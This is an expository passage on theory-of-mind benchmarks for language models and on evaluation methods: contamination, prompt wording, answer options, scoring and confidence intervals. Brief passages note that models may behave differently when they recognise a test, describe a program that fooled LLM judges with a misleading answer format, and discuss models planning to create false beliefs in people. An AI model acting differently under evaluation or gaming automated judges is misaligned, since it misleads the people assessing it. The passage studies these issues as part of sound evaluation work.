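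Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, showed why such controls were necessary. He took two of Kosinski's tasks and altered details in ways that should have changed the answer. For example, he made the container transparent, so the person could see its contents regardless of the label. The November 2022 version of GPT-3 still predicted a false belief. Ullman argued that testers should start from scepticism and give failures like these more weight than a high average score. A model that has only learned how such stories usually end will pass every story that follows the usual pattern, so testers need stories that depart from it to detect the problem.

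Kosinski revised his stories after reviewers' comments and added the true-belief controls. The GPT-3 models then scored much lower. The January 2022 version fell from 70% to 5%, and the November 2022 version fell from 90% to 60% with the revised stories, then to 20% with the controls added. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, solving 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the Sally-Anne tasks.

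The drop to 20% supports Ullman's doubts about the earlier results, but it doesn't prove that GPT-3 was relying on a shortcut. A model that got 82% of the stories right, with independent errors, would also solve about 20% of the tasks. The scores for each kind of story would help distinguish these explanations. Errors concentrated in the true-belief controls would suggest a learned script, while errors spread over all eight stories would suggest general unreliability.

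Kosinski used an analysis of 178 studies of children to compare GPT-4's score of 75% to the performance of six-year-olds. The comparison is loose because studies of children usually score answers more leniently, which puts the model at a disadvantage. Supporting the claim that GPT-4 has the theory of mind of a six-year-old would require testing children on the same eight linked stories.

Kosinski also objected to Ullman's reasoning. He argued that failures on a few stories do not show how often a model fails, and that a failure can have causes unrelated to theory of mind. For example, some children fail an item on an intelligence test because they do not know what a regatta is. GPT-3 might similarly have failed the transparent-container story because it did not understand transparency.

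In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested explanations for models' errors by changing the transparent-container story a little at a time. Their results suggest that models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. They lacked common sense about seeing, which theory of mind depends on. The finding helps explain the models' errors, but it does not make their predictions about people more dependable.

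### Comparing models with adults

Ullman's argument assumes that people handle such alterations easily. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues checked this with 757 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). The GPT models did badly on the altered stories, as Ullman had found, but people also failed half of the alterations. Some of the stories may be confusing, and failing a confusing story is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability people have.

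The check was part of a larger comparison between language models and 1,907 people. Strachan and colleagues gave each model five tests, repeating each test 15 times in separate conversations. Four of the tests were available online, so they also wrote new items for those four with the same logic. The table compares the models with people on the original items.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
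|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | Better | Similar | Worse |
| Strange stories | Better | Similar | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Worse | Better |

The faux pas results seem strange because Meta's LLaMA2-70B was the weakest of the three models on the other tests. The key question was whether the speaker knew the relevant fact, such as whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The accepted answer was always no, but GPT-4 usually replied that the story did not include this information. Strachan and colleagues examined 349 responses from the two GPT models, and only two stated that the speaker knew.

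Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for GPT-4's low score. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might have generated the right answer but been unable to select it over others, or it might have inferred the most likely answer but been too cautious to commit to it. They then asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know. GPT-4 got every item right, which supports the third explanation. Its original answer was also a defensible reading of the story, so the low score partly reflects a marking rule that requires inferences beyond what the story states.

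LLaMA2-70B's success had a simpler explanation. The correct answer was always "no", the speaker did not know, so a model that always gave that answer would get full marks. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker did not know the fact, suggested that the speaker did know, or gave no clue. People and both GPT models changed their answers accordingly. LLaMA2-70B gave much the same answers when the speaker seemed to know as when there was no clue. For every story, it also answered that somebody had said something offensive, even when nobody had.

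Winnie Street and colleagues tested longer chains of belief, from second-order to sixth-order, in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024). "I think you believe that she knows" is third-order because it involves three mental states. Models and adults read short stories and judged whether statements about the characters were true. GPT-4 performed as well as the adults, and Flan-PaLM, a Google model, came close.

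Sentences with five or six nested clauses are hard to read whatever their subject, so Street and colleagues included factual statements with equally complicated grammar. If a model gets the factual statements right but those about beliefs wrong, the grammar is probably not the cause. The control is less helpful when the model gets both right. People may misunderstand a sixth-order sentence because they cannot hold it all in memory, whereas a language model can process the whole text at once. Matching adults on such sentences does not require the same skill as understanding a tense conversation between six people.

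### Written tests in 2026

Models have since become much stronger, and many of the older tests no longer distinguish the best ones. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 8,513 items in Chinese and English, covering 46 kinds of task. For tasks that appeared in earlier benchmarks, average accuracy on an item was most often between 90% and 100%. Overall, the Llama 2 models of 2023 scored 45–55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, from late 2025, scored above 80%.

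The models mostly scored between 80% and 95% on questions about emotions, desires and non-literal language. Second-order false beliefs were about 15% harder than first-order ones. The models did poorly on perception, meaning what another person can see or otherwise sense. Their median score there was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that the models were making a consistent mistake, perhaps answering from the wrong viewpoint, or that some of the official answers were doubtful.

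The test conditions may also have contributed, because Tong and colleagues required the models to reply at once with the letter of an option. Working out what someone across a table can see often takes several steps, whereas recognising that a character is sad may take only one. CogToM's perception tasks also include spatial ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had trouble with other viewpoints in SPACE too. A low perception score may therefore measure spatial reasoning without written steps more than theory of mind.

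In *CoMMET*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found no comparable weakness. They turned an established picture-booklet test into 591 illustrated stories, told in stages with questions along the way. In one, a child asks his grandfather for the big apple on a tree. Leaves hide the largest apple from Grandpa, so he picks the medium one, the biggest he can see. Models answered in their own words and received feedback before the story continued. They got credit for a story only if they answered all its questions correctly.

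The table gives results for the 399 stories that can be understood without the pictures, as percentages of stories solved from text alone.

| Type of story | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stories | 76.1 | 78.7 | 87.5 | 93.2 |
| Belief | 84.4 | 92.4 | 96.2 | 98.1 |
| Perception | 87.5 | 85.7 | 100.0 | 85.7 |
| Intention | 66.7 | 66.7 | 76.2 | 90.5 |
| Belief and desire combined | 25.0 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 57.1 |

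Claude Opus 4.7 roughly matched people on perception, and GPT-5.4 did better. This result probably differs from CogToM's more because of the tasks and answer format than because the models are newer, since even the older GPT-4o scored 85.7% here.

The stories that combined belief and desire were the hardest for people and for all three models in the table. In one, Leo tells his mother that he wants a toy car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants a robot, but she doesn't hear. The cars have sold out, so she buys a robot instead and apologises that the shop had run out of what he asked for. Leo is surprised to find a robot in the bag. To explain his surprise, one has to recognise that he thought she had heard him, so he took her apology to mean that the robots had sold out.

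People solved only a quarter of these stories, but that figure is not very reliable. Several of the human scores are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests only about eight attempts each. Explaining Leo's surprise also takes a long answer, and somebody who understands it may leave out a step. Claude's score on this category fell from 57.1% to 28.6% when it was also given the pictures, so its lead over people here is not secure, though its lead across all the stories is large either way.

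### From stating a belief to using it

These results all come from answering questions about characters, whereas people mostly use theory of mind to decide what to do. SimpleToM, a 2024 benchmark by Yuling Gu and colleagues, separates recognising what someone knows from predicting their behaviour. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed packet of crisps that have gone mouldy. One question is whether the shopper knows about the mould, and another is whether the shopper will pay for the crisps or complain. Gu and colleagues found that models usually recognised that the shopper did not know, but were much less reliable at predicting that the shopper would pay.

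*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) uses these prediction questions as false-belief items. They are a stricter test than asking about the belief directly, because a model must recognise what the shopper doesn't know and also work out what follows from it.

In a position paper, Matthew Riemer and colleagues called theory of mind benchmarks "broken" for language models. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Riemer's team distinguishes literal theory of mind, predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, adapting to them. If an opponent at rock, paper, scissors always plays rock, a model with literal theory of mind predicts rock, while one with functional theory of mind also plays paper. Riemer's team found that predicting others' behavior successfully does not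 guarantee adapting to it successfully, and argued that most benchmarks measure only prediction.

The benchmarks are worth keeping even if one accepts this distinction, because failures are still informative. A model that cannot say where Sally will look is unlikely to be good at helping her find the marble. Strachan and colleagues likewise distinguish the ability to infer a mental state from the tendency to act on it. Li and colleagues consider current abilities sufficient for structured jobs such as screening text for psychological symptoms, but not for replacing clinical judgement. It is fair to call the benchmarks "broken" if a tester wants to know how a model will treat a partner and has only its answers about stories.

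Researchers have also responded by building tests in which a model must act. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, used a game about Schelling points, choices that people settle on without communicating because each expects the other to find them obvious. Two models each play a person with a given profession. Both see the same four words and must pick the same one, without exchanging messages. In an invented example, a chef and a gardener see "oven", "spade", "herb" and "time". The best word depends on what each player knows:

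- If both know the other's profession, the natural choice is "herb", which suits them both.
- If the chef knows about the gardener but the gardener knows nothing about the chef, the chef should pick "spade". The gardener has no reason to think of ovens or herbs, and knows that the chef can work this out.
- If neither knows the other's profession, both should pick "time", a common word with no connection to either job.

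The prompts state who knows what and that both players know this. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game in sixteen, or about 6%.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. Most of the others, which were generally much smaller, chose it only 20–30% of the time when just one player knew the other's profession. The player with more knowledge often picked the word for its own job or the shared word, as though the partner had the same information.

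When neither player knew about the other, nearly all the models failed with ordinary prompts. Even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's identity and knowledge. The models do have difficulty ignoring private information, but the scoring makes it look somewhat worse than it is. Rocca and colleagues worked out the expected words by reasoning about ideal players, though real pairs of people might not settle on "time". Two models that matched on a different word got no credit, even though they had achieved the goal of the game.

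Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to create beliefs in other people. A model receives a goal, such as making Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen. It can move objects and send people in and out of rooms, but it cannot tell Olivia anything. One solution is to bring her into the kitchen while the machine is there, send her out, and then move the machine without her seeing. Harder goals involve second-order beliefs, or several beliefs that must all be in place at the end.

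Slater and colleagues gave 600 tasks to six models and to 40 people, who did 15 each. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to beat the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results did not differ significantly from theirs. People had the advantage of moving things with a mouse on a visual display, and they had already passed two simple tasks of the same kind. They were also more consistent than any model when the setting changed, for example from a hotel to a military base, which should not matter.

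The study also compared acting with answering questions about the same situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false-belief tasks were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it answered questions. At that ratio, a model that passes 80% of the question tasks (odds of 4 to 1) would pass 33% of the acting tasks (odds of 1 to 2). Slater and colleagues could not confirm any difference for GPT-5.

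Part of the gap that Riemer's team described had therefore closed, at least for one strong model and in a simple world. But the people in these scenarios only watch and remember. They do not respond to the model, change their plans or become suspicious, so the test provides little evidence of how well a model adapts to a partner over time.

Both people and models had more trouble creating false beliefs than true ones. Slater and colleagues call this encouraging, because deceiving someone usually requires a false belief. But creating a false belief may just take more planning, since the model has to prevent the person from seeing the truth. If so, the difference isn't a sign of honesty and could disappear as models get better at planning.

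### What a pass means for a language model

Psychologists validated the false-belief task on children, and a child who passes has almost certainly never read about it. A language model's training data probably includes many copies of the Sally-Anne version of the task, along with explanations of the right answer. A correct answer can therefore be much weaker evidence of theory of mind in a model than in a child.

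Kosinski reasonably replies that his stories were new, and that remembering the answer to an old one would not help with all eight versions. He adds that exposure to similar stories is not in itself a problem, since children also seem to develop theory of mind through stories and conversations about people with different beliefs. He argues that it matters in practice if models behave as if they have theory of mind, but does not claim to have settled whether they actually have it.

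Kosinski makes a stronger case that GPT-4 could often adapt what it had learned to small changes in a story than that the tasks measure a distinct ability. He notes that models' scores on his two types of task correlate at 0.98, and infers that a single factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs, produces both sets of scores. But his 11 models range from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and scores on almost any two language tests would rise together over such a range. The correlation could equally reflect general skill with text.

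The tasks may also be difficult for children and language models for different reasons. A child who knows that the marble is in the box must set that knowledge aside to say where Sally will look. Strachan and colleagues suggest that this may be no challenge for a language model, which has no position of its own in the scene and can treat Sally's belief as one more fact in the text. If they are right, a model can pass without being able to set aside its own knowledge, the skill that makes the task a milestone for children.

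The word game supports this suggestion. Each model had a profession and private information, and when neither player knew the other's profession, most failures came from a player picking the word that suited itself. Young children make a similar mistake about Sally, and the models made theirs even though the prompt stated what their partner did not know. Anyone who plans to use a model as a negotiator or tutor should therefore test it by giving it information that the other person lacks and checking whether it takes the difference into account.

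## Running the tests and scoring the answers

A benchmark supplies items and a scoring rule, but the tester chooses the prompts, examples, tools and thinking time. This choice is called **elicitation**, and it can determine whether the model succeeds. For instance, GPT-4 did badly on faux pas stories until Strachan and colleagues asked which answer was more likely. A failure may mean that the model lacks a capability, or only that the test did not elicit it.

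A hypothetical test has 40 short stories with five questions each, for a total of 200. Every question is about what the characters know or believe and has four options. Before running the test, the tester has to decide exactly what to test.

### The bare model or the whole system

Testers should record a model's exact version and the date, because two versions of GPT-3 released ten months apart got very different scores on Kosinski's false-belief tasks. Even these details may not fully identify what was tested. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that commercial services process inputs in undisclosed ways and may route them among several models.

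The tester must also decide which tools to allow. A bare model only receives and produces text, whereas the system people use may also search the web, run code or call other AI systems. Tools can greatly change the result. For example, GPT-3 scored nearly perfectly on StepGame when combined with a logic program.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and a score for the model alone would not represent what users get. However, a tool can do the work that the test is meant to measure. If a system can look up historical events online, a test of its memory for history instead tests its ability to search. A system with web access might also find the answers to a public benchmark.

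Whether to give the model tools should depend on what the tester wants to claim. A company that plans to use a system with a calendar and a code runner should test it with both. Somebody who wants to know whether the model itself can reason about dates should test it without them. Running the test both ways, where possible, shows how much the tools contribute. With either setup, models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so scores may not reflect how they behave in use.

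### Keeping the answers out of the training data

Burnell and colleagues also set conditions for the tasks. Each task should target a particular ability, so that testers can tell what a failure means. The items should be held out (never shown to developers or the public). An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from easy to hard for people and vary in format, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower every score.

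The main reason for holding items out is **contamination**, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) reports a large effect on SciEval, a science benchmark that combines fixed public questions with newly generated ones. GPT-4 answered 65% of the public physics questions correctly but only 26% of the generated ones. The generated questions may also have been harder, in which case contamination explains only part of the gap. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but in 2026 Burnell and colleagues still considered public benchmarks vulnerable to contamination.

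Testers can search the training data for copies of the test items, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, but outsiders rarely have access to that data. They can instead write their own items and keep them private. Sending the items to a commercial service weakens this protection, because the company that runs the service receives them. Testers should at least check that the company will not train on them.

For a benchmark that is already public, a tester can change the names, numbers or objects in the items and see whether the score falls. A Sally-Anne story, for example, might be set on a ship instead of in a school, with a key in place of the marble. Rewriting prevents a model from relying on exact recall, but Fodor notes that models can also learn the form and structure of a set of questions. A model that has seen many Sally-Anne stories may therefore have an advantage on the ship version too.

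Another check uses items written after the model's training ended, such as questions about a newly published story. These cannot have been in the training data, though they may resemble older items that were. They lose this advantage once developers train newer models on them.

These comparisons work only if the old and new items are equally difficult. One way to check is to give both sets to people. If people do equally well on both and the model does much worse on the new ones, contamination becomes a more likely explanation.

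### Wording the questions

Rewording can also lower a score without any contamination. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and used a language model to rephrase them without changing the answers. For example, a problem about the thickness of four books became a polite request or a description of an artist's studio. They tested eight fairly small open models on all the versions.

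Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of the GSM8K mathematics problems in their original wording. Its score fell to 38.2% when it had to get every version of a problem right to receive credit, and rose to 99.2% when one correct version was enough.

Both extreme figures are poor estimates of Phi-4's ability. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 20 versions right on only 36% of problems (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). On four-option questions, random guessing on each of 20 versions would almost always produce at least one right answer. The results for particular kinds of rewording are easier to interpret. Across all the models and benchmarks, adding white space made 11.7% of previously correct answers wrong, while breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% wrong.

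Some of these losses may come from errors in the test. Language models wrote the rewordings, checked them and graded the answers, and Thakur and colleagues did not compare the results with human judgements. If a rewording accidentally dropped one of the books' measurements, a model that correctly replied that it lacked information would lose the mark. Contamination could also have contributed, because GSM8K has been public since 2021 and a model may have been trained on the original wording.

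The tester with 200 story questions should write several versions of the instructions and report the average score and the spread. With one rewording per problem, Thakur and colleagues detected only 30% of the problems on which a model's success depended on the wording. With five, they detected 74%. It is also wise to refine the instructions on separate practice items. Choosing the best of ten prompts on the test itself would inflate the score, because the best one will have done well partly by luck.

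### Showing or hiding the options

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but the options provide information. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on the same questions from 15 benchmarks, with and without options. All the models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could reason with the options in view. Blind guessing could not account for this, because nearly every model still did better with options after a bonus for guessing was added to its free-text score.

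Some of the gap may come from scoring. A program compared each free-text answer with the official one using fixed rules, so it could have rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. But the models also did well when they saw the options without the question. On PIQA, a test of everyday physics, all but one of the reasoning models (models trained to reason at length before answering) scored above 80% this way, compared with 50% for guessing. The wrong answers evidently contain clues. More recent models show a similar gap. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found that scores fell by 12 to 39 points when models had to compute an answer instead of choosing one.

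Answer options can also lower a model's score. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) removed them from HiToM, a benchmark about what characters believe about one another's beliefs, in which the options may list as many as 15 containers. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. Its written reasoning suggested that it had been looking for reasons to pick one of the listed containers instead of following the story. The effect of options therefore depends on the task, and the story test would be more informative if the model also answered some questions in its own words. Raman and colleagues suggest another solution, letting the model reason first and showing it the options only when it has to choose. This works less well for reasoning models, which may start reasoning again when the options appear.

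### Adding worked examples

Few-shot prompts raised many of GPT-3's scores, but they also give the tester more choices to make. Su and colleagues changed only the character that separates the worked examples, such as a comma, a line break or a hash sign. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, the test of 57 school and professional subjects. The gap between the best and worst character was 18 to 29 points for three small open models. GPT-4o's score ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign.

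GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across the 30 characters, so most of them gave scores well above 33%. But a tester who happened to choose the question mark would have badly underestimated the model. Su and colleagues could also rank any of the three open models first by choosing the right character. Telling the model in the prompt which character separated the examples made the scores more stable.

The models in that study date from 2024, and worked examples have since become less useful. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that they added little or nothing to the mathematics scores of recent models, and *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that worked examples of reasoning lowered the scores of five small and medium-sized reasoning models. With such a model, a tester can reasonably start without examples and add them only if the model misinterprets the task or the answer format.

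### Setting the thinking time

Many current models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Too little reasoning can hide a capability, which is probably why GPT-5.1 scored far below GPT-5 on QSTRBench, the test of formal spatial and temporal relations.

Gong and colleagues found the opposite pattern on HiToM, where OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest setting and 69.3% at its highest. They concluded that long deliberation harms reasoning about other people's beliefs. But the setting made little difference on their two other theory of mind benchmarks, which have simpler questions.

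Their limit on output length may be another explanation. They capped outputs at 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were mostly 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, so the limit may have cut off many of them before the model reached a conclusion. When Gong and colleagues made a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, stop after 1,500 tokens and give an answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. The score may have risen because the model no longer overthought the questions, or because it now always gave an answer.

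A tester can distinguish these explanations by setting a generous limit and counting the unfinished answers. Running at least a sample of items at several thinking-time settings also helps. If the score rises steadily with thinking time, the best estimate of the model's ability comes from the highest setting, but the performance users will get is best estimated at the setting they will have.

### Sampling answers and scoring them

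A model may answer the same question differently each time, so using a single answer per item adds noise to the score. *evalci* (2026) notes that the scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Collecting several answers to each item and averaging their scores reduces this noise.

Repeated answers help only up to a point, because they reduce the noise within each item but don't add items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across items from 0 to 100%. In that case, two answers per item instead of one cut the variance of the overall score (the square of its standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

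Setting the temperature to 0 makes answers more consistent, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time at its usual temperature. At temperature 0, it would always give the more probable answer and score 100% on that item. On an item it gets right 40% of the time, it would score 0%. The scores would vary less between runs, but they would misrepresent how the model behaves at the temperature people use.

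Scoring can introduce errors as large as any caused by the prompt. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave models the same questions with 12 different sets of instructions. On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, they first scored Google's Gemma-2 by a common method that compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options. Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions. When a second language model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers matched the official ones, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the instructions fell from 28 points to half a point.

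Thakur and colleagues, who also used a language model as judge, did find large effects of wording, but they rewrote the problems, whereas Hua and colleagues varied only the instructions and the answer format. An average can also stay the same while individual answers change. In Hua and colleagues' study, human checkers found that all 12 sets of instructions led to the same verdict on 73% of the questions they examined, so the instructions made a difference on the other 27%. An average over many items is therefore more dependable than a conclusion from one story.

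Language models make mistakes as judges too. Fodor describes a program that gave the same reply to every instruction, in a format designed to mislead automated judges, and fooled even GPT-4 about 80% of the time, so people should check a sample of the verdicts. Testers should also keep a separate count of answers that the scoring program could not read, since *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found that these explained much of the difference in accuracy between formats. For the story test, a reply such as "the basket, because she didn't see him move it" should count as correct even if the program was written to look for the letter B.

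### Collecting a human baseline

A score of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same items. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education (high school in the United States). They require this much schooling because many real situations call for knowledge gained through education and experience. The resulting baseline may be higher than one for the whole population.

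People and systems should work under the same conditions, with the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. If the system can use a calculator, the participants should be allowed one too. This rule would exclude many published comparisons, such as Kosinski's comparison of GPT-4 with six-year-olds. Fully equal conditions are still hard to achieve, partly because people, unlike models, get tired and bored when they read 40 stories in a row.

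Burnell and colleagues would report the percentage of people that a system outperforms. Suppose 100 adults take the story test and the model does better than 30 of them. With that sample, the true percentage could easily be anywhere from 21% to 39%, even before counting the uncertainty in the model's own score. SimpleBench's sample of nine people would give a much wider range.

### Reporting the uncertainty

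Suppose the model gets 150 of the 200 story questions right, or 75%. Miller treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible items. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For independent items that are either right or wrong, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.031

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 6 points, in each direction, so it runs from about 69% to 81%. If the tester repeated the procedure many times with new items, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on the larger pool.

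Some of the 150 correct answers may be lucky guesses. If the model knows a share s of the answers and guesses blindly among the k options on the rest, its expected accuracy is s + (1 − s)/k. Solving for s gives a formula that Raman and colleagues also use:

s = (k × accuracy − 1) / (k − 1) = (4 × 0.75 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67

A model that knew roughly 133 answers and guessed the other 67 would guess about 17 correctly, for a total of 150. The correction assumes blind guessing, but a model that can rule out two options will guess better than that, so 67% may still overestimate what it knows.

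The questions are also not independent, because five of them share each story. A model that misunderstands who left the room may get several wrong at once. Miller's formula for grouped items corrects for this by multiplying the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1) × r), where m is the number of questions in each equal-sized group and r is the correlation between scores within a group. If r is 0.5, the multiplier is √(1 + 4 × 0.5) = √3, or about 1.73, and the interval widens to about 10 points in each direction. The 200 questions then provide only as much information as about 67 independent ones.

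| Treatment of the 150 correct answers | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent items | 75% | 69–81% |
| Independent items, corrected for guessing | 67% | 59–75% |
| Five questions per story, correlation 0.5 | 75% | 65–85% |
| Five questions per story, corrected for guessing | 67% | 53–81% |

The effect can be even larger in real tests. On DROP, a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he accounted for the grouping. The best remedy is to use more stories. With the same total of 200 questions, asking two about each of 100 stories would give an interval of about ±7 points.

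A comparison between two models can be more precise than either score. Suppose a second model gets 156 of the 200 right, a lead of 3 points. If the tester treats the two scores as unrelated and the items as independent, the interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +11 points. But both models answered the same questions and may tend to miss the same ones. If the second model was right on ten questions that the first got wrong, and wrong on four that the first got right, comparing them question by question narrows the interval to about −1 to +7 points. The lead could still be due to chance, but a large advantage for either model is unlikely.

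These intervals cover only the choice of items, not the effects of wording, separators, thinking time and scoring, which often exceeded 10 points in the studies above. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that studies publish at least the exact prompt template, the settings for generating answers, the policy on item order, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining the results. With that information, another tester can repeat the run exactly, then change one choice at a time to see whether the 75% changes.

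## Checking that the scores measure the intended capabilities

A larger set of stories would narrow the uncertainty around the model's 75% on the story test. But even a very precise score could come from a test of something else, such as careful reading. To find out whether a test measures theory of mind, researchers can look for four kinds of evidence:

- **Content.** The questions cover the whole capability and demand little else.
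- **Convergence.** Models that do well on the test also do well on other tests of the same capability.
- **Discrimination.** The scores agree less closely with scores on tests of different capabilities.
- **Prediction.** The scores forecast how models will do at something outside the test.

### How often researchers check

Bean and colleagues reviewed how benchmark makers deal with these questions. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by a language model cut them to 522. Then 29 experts picked the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

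| What the papers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
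| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were of disputed concepts, so two benchmarks with the same label could measure different things. The percentages are approximate. For the 46 papers that were each read by two experts, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

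### Content

The content check compares the test's questions with the definition of the ability. All the questions in the story test are about what characters know or believe, but theory of mind also includes working out wishes and feelings and predicting actions. The tester can add questions on these, or keep the test as it is and claim only that it measures how well a model tracks beliefs in short stories. Bean and colleagues recommend scoring the parts of a composite ability separately. In their review, 61.2% of the benchmarks aimed to measure composite abilities.

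The source of the items also limits what they cover. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the items came from whatever data was easily available, and another 27.0% relied on such data in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle harder ones. Stories from children's psychology tests have a similar limitation, because many are about an object that is moved while somebody is away.

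A test can also depend too much on abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. The tester can check for this by reading the 50 wrong answers. If most come from confusing two characters with similar names, the test partly measures reading, and the stories need more distinct names.

In the ADeLe study, Zhou and colleagues did a content check on a much larger scale. GPT-4o rated every item in their collection on each of their 18 scales, and its ratings agreed closely with levels that five people settled on for a sample of items (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect). The researchers then looked for two faults in benchmarks. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its items do not span a range of levels on the ability it is meant to measure. It lacks specificity if its items also require other abilities. The Civil Service Examination benchmark, for example, is meant to test logical reasoning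 but also requires considerable levels of almost every other ability on the list.

The ADeLe Team later summarised the match between claims and demands for 14 benchmarks as a percentage:

| Match | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 40% | SciBench |
| 33% | Omni-Math |
| 25% | ChemLLMBench |
| 17% | MMLU-Pro, Math |
| 0% | Civil Service Exam, Data Analysis, LSAT, MedCalcBench, MenatQA, Reasoning, SAT, TempReason, TimeQA |

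The percentages are consistent with dividing the number of claimed abilities that a benchmark measures by the total number of abilities claimed or measured. SciBench's 40% would then be two abilities out of five. This standard is strict because each unclaimed ability that a benchmark also requires lowers its percentage, even if it measures all the claimed ones.

TimeQA and TempReason got 0% because their entries list the same two abilities, everyday knowledge and quantitative and logical reasoning, and neither ability was both claimed and measured. ADeLe has no scale for temporal reasoning, so the 0% is weak evidence against them as tests of temporal reasoning. The narrow range of difficulty of their items is stronger evidence against them, because it makes them poor at distinguishing a fairly good model from a very good one. None of the 14 entries includes mind modelling, so the audit provides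 no evidence for or against any test of theory of mind.

### Convergence and discrimination

A tester can check convergence by giving the same models several tests of theory of mind, such as false-belief stories, hints and faux pas, and seeing whether the tests rank the models similarly. If the rankings differ, this does not show which test is at fault. GPT-4's poor faux pas score, for example, came largely from a marking rule that penalised cautious answers.

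Agreement between two tests can also be misleading, because they may share a format as well as a capability. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed solving this by measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Suppose a tester writes questions about beliefs and about spatial layouts, each in a multiple-choice version and a version that models answer in their own words. The table shows two possible sets of results, with invented numbers.

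| Pair of tests | If the capability matters most | If the format matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, both formats | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Beliefs and space, both multiple-choice | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Beliefs (multiple-choice) and space (own words) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the right-hand column, the multiple-choice belief test has more in common with the multiple-choice spatial test than with the other belief test. It would therefore be a poor measure of theory of mind, even if its scores were reliable.

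*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, although existing benchmarks do not pair every capability with every format. It drops four benchmarks that barely separate the models and four whose rankings depend on how the models format their answers. It then compares how the remaining 48 rank the models.

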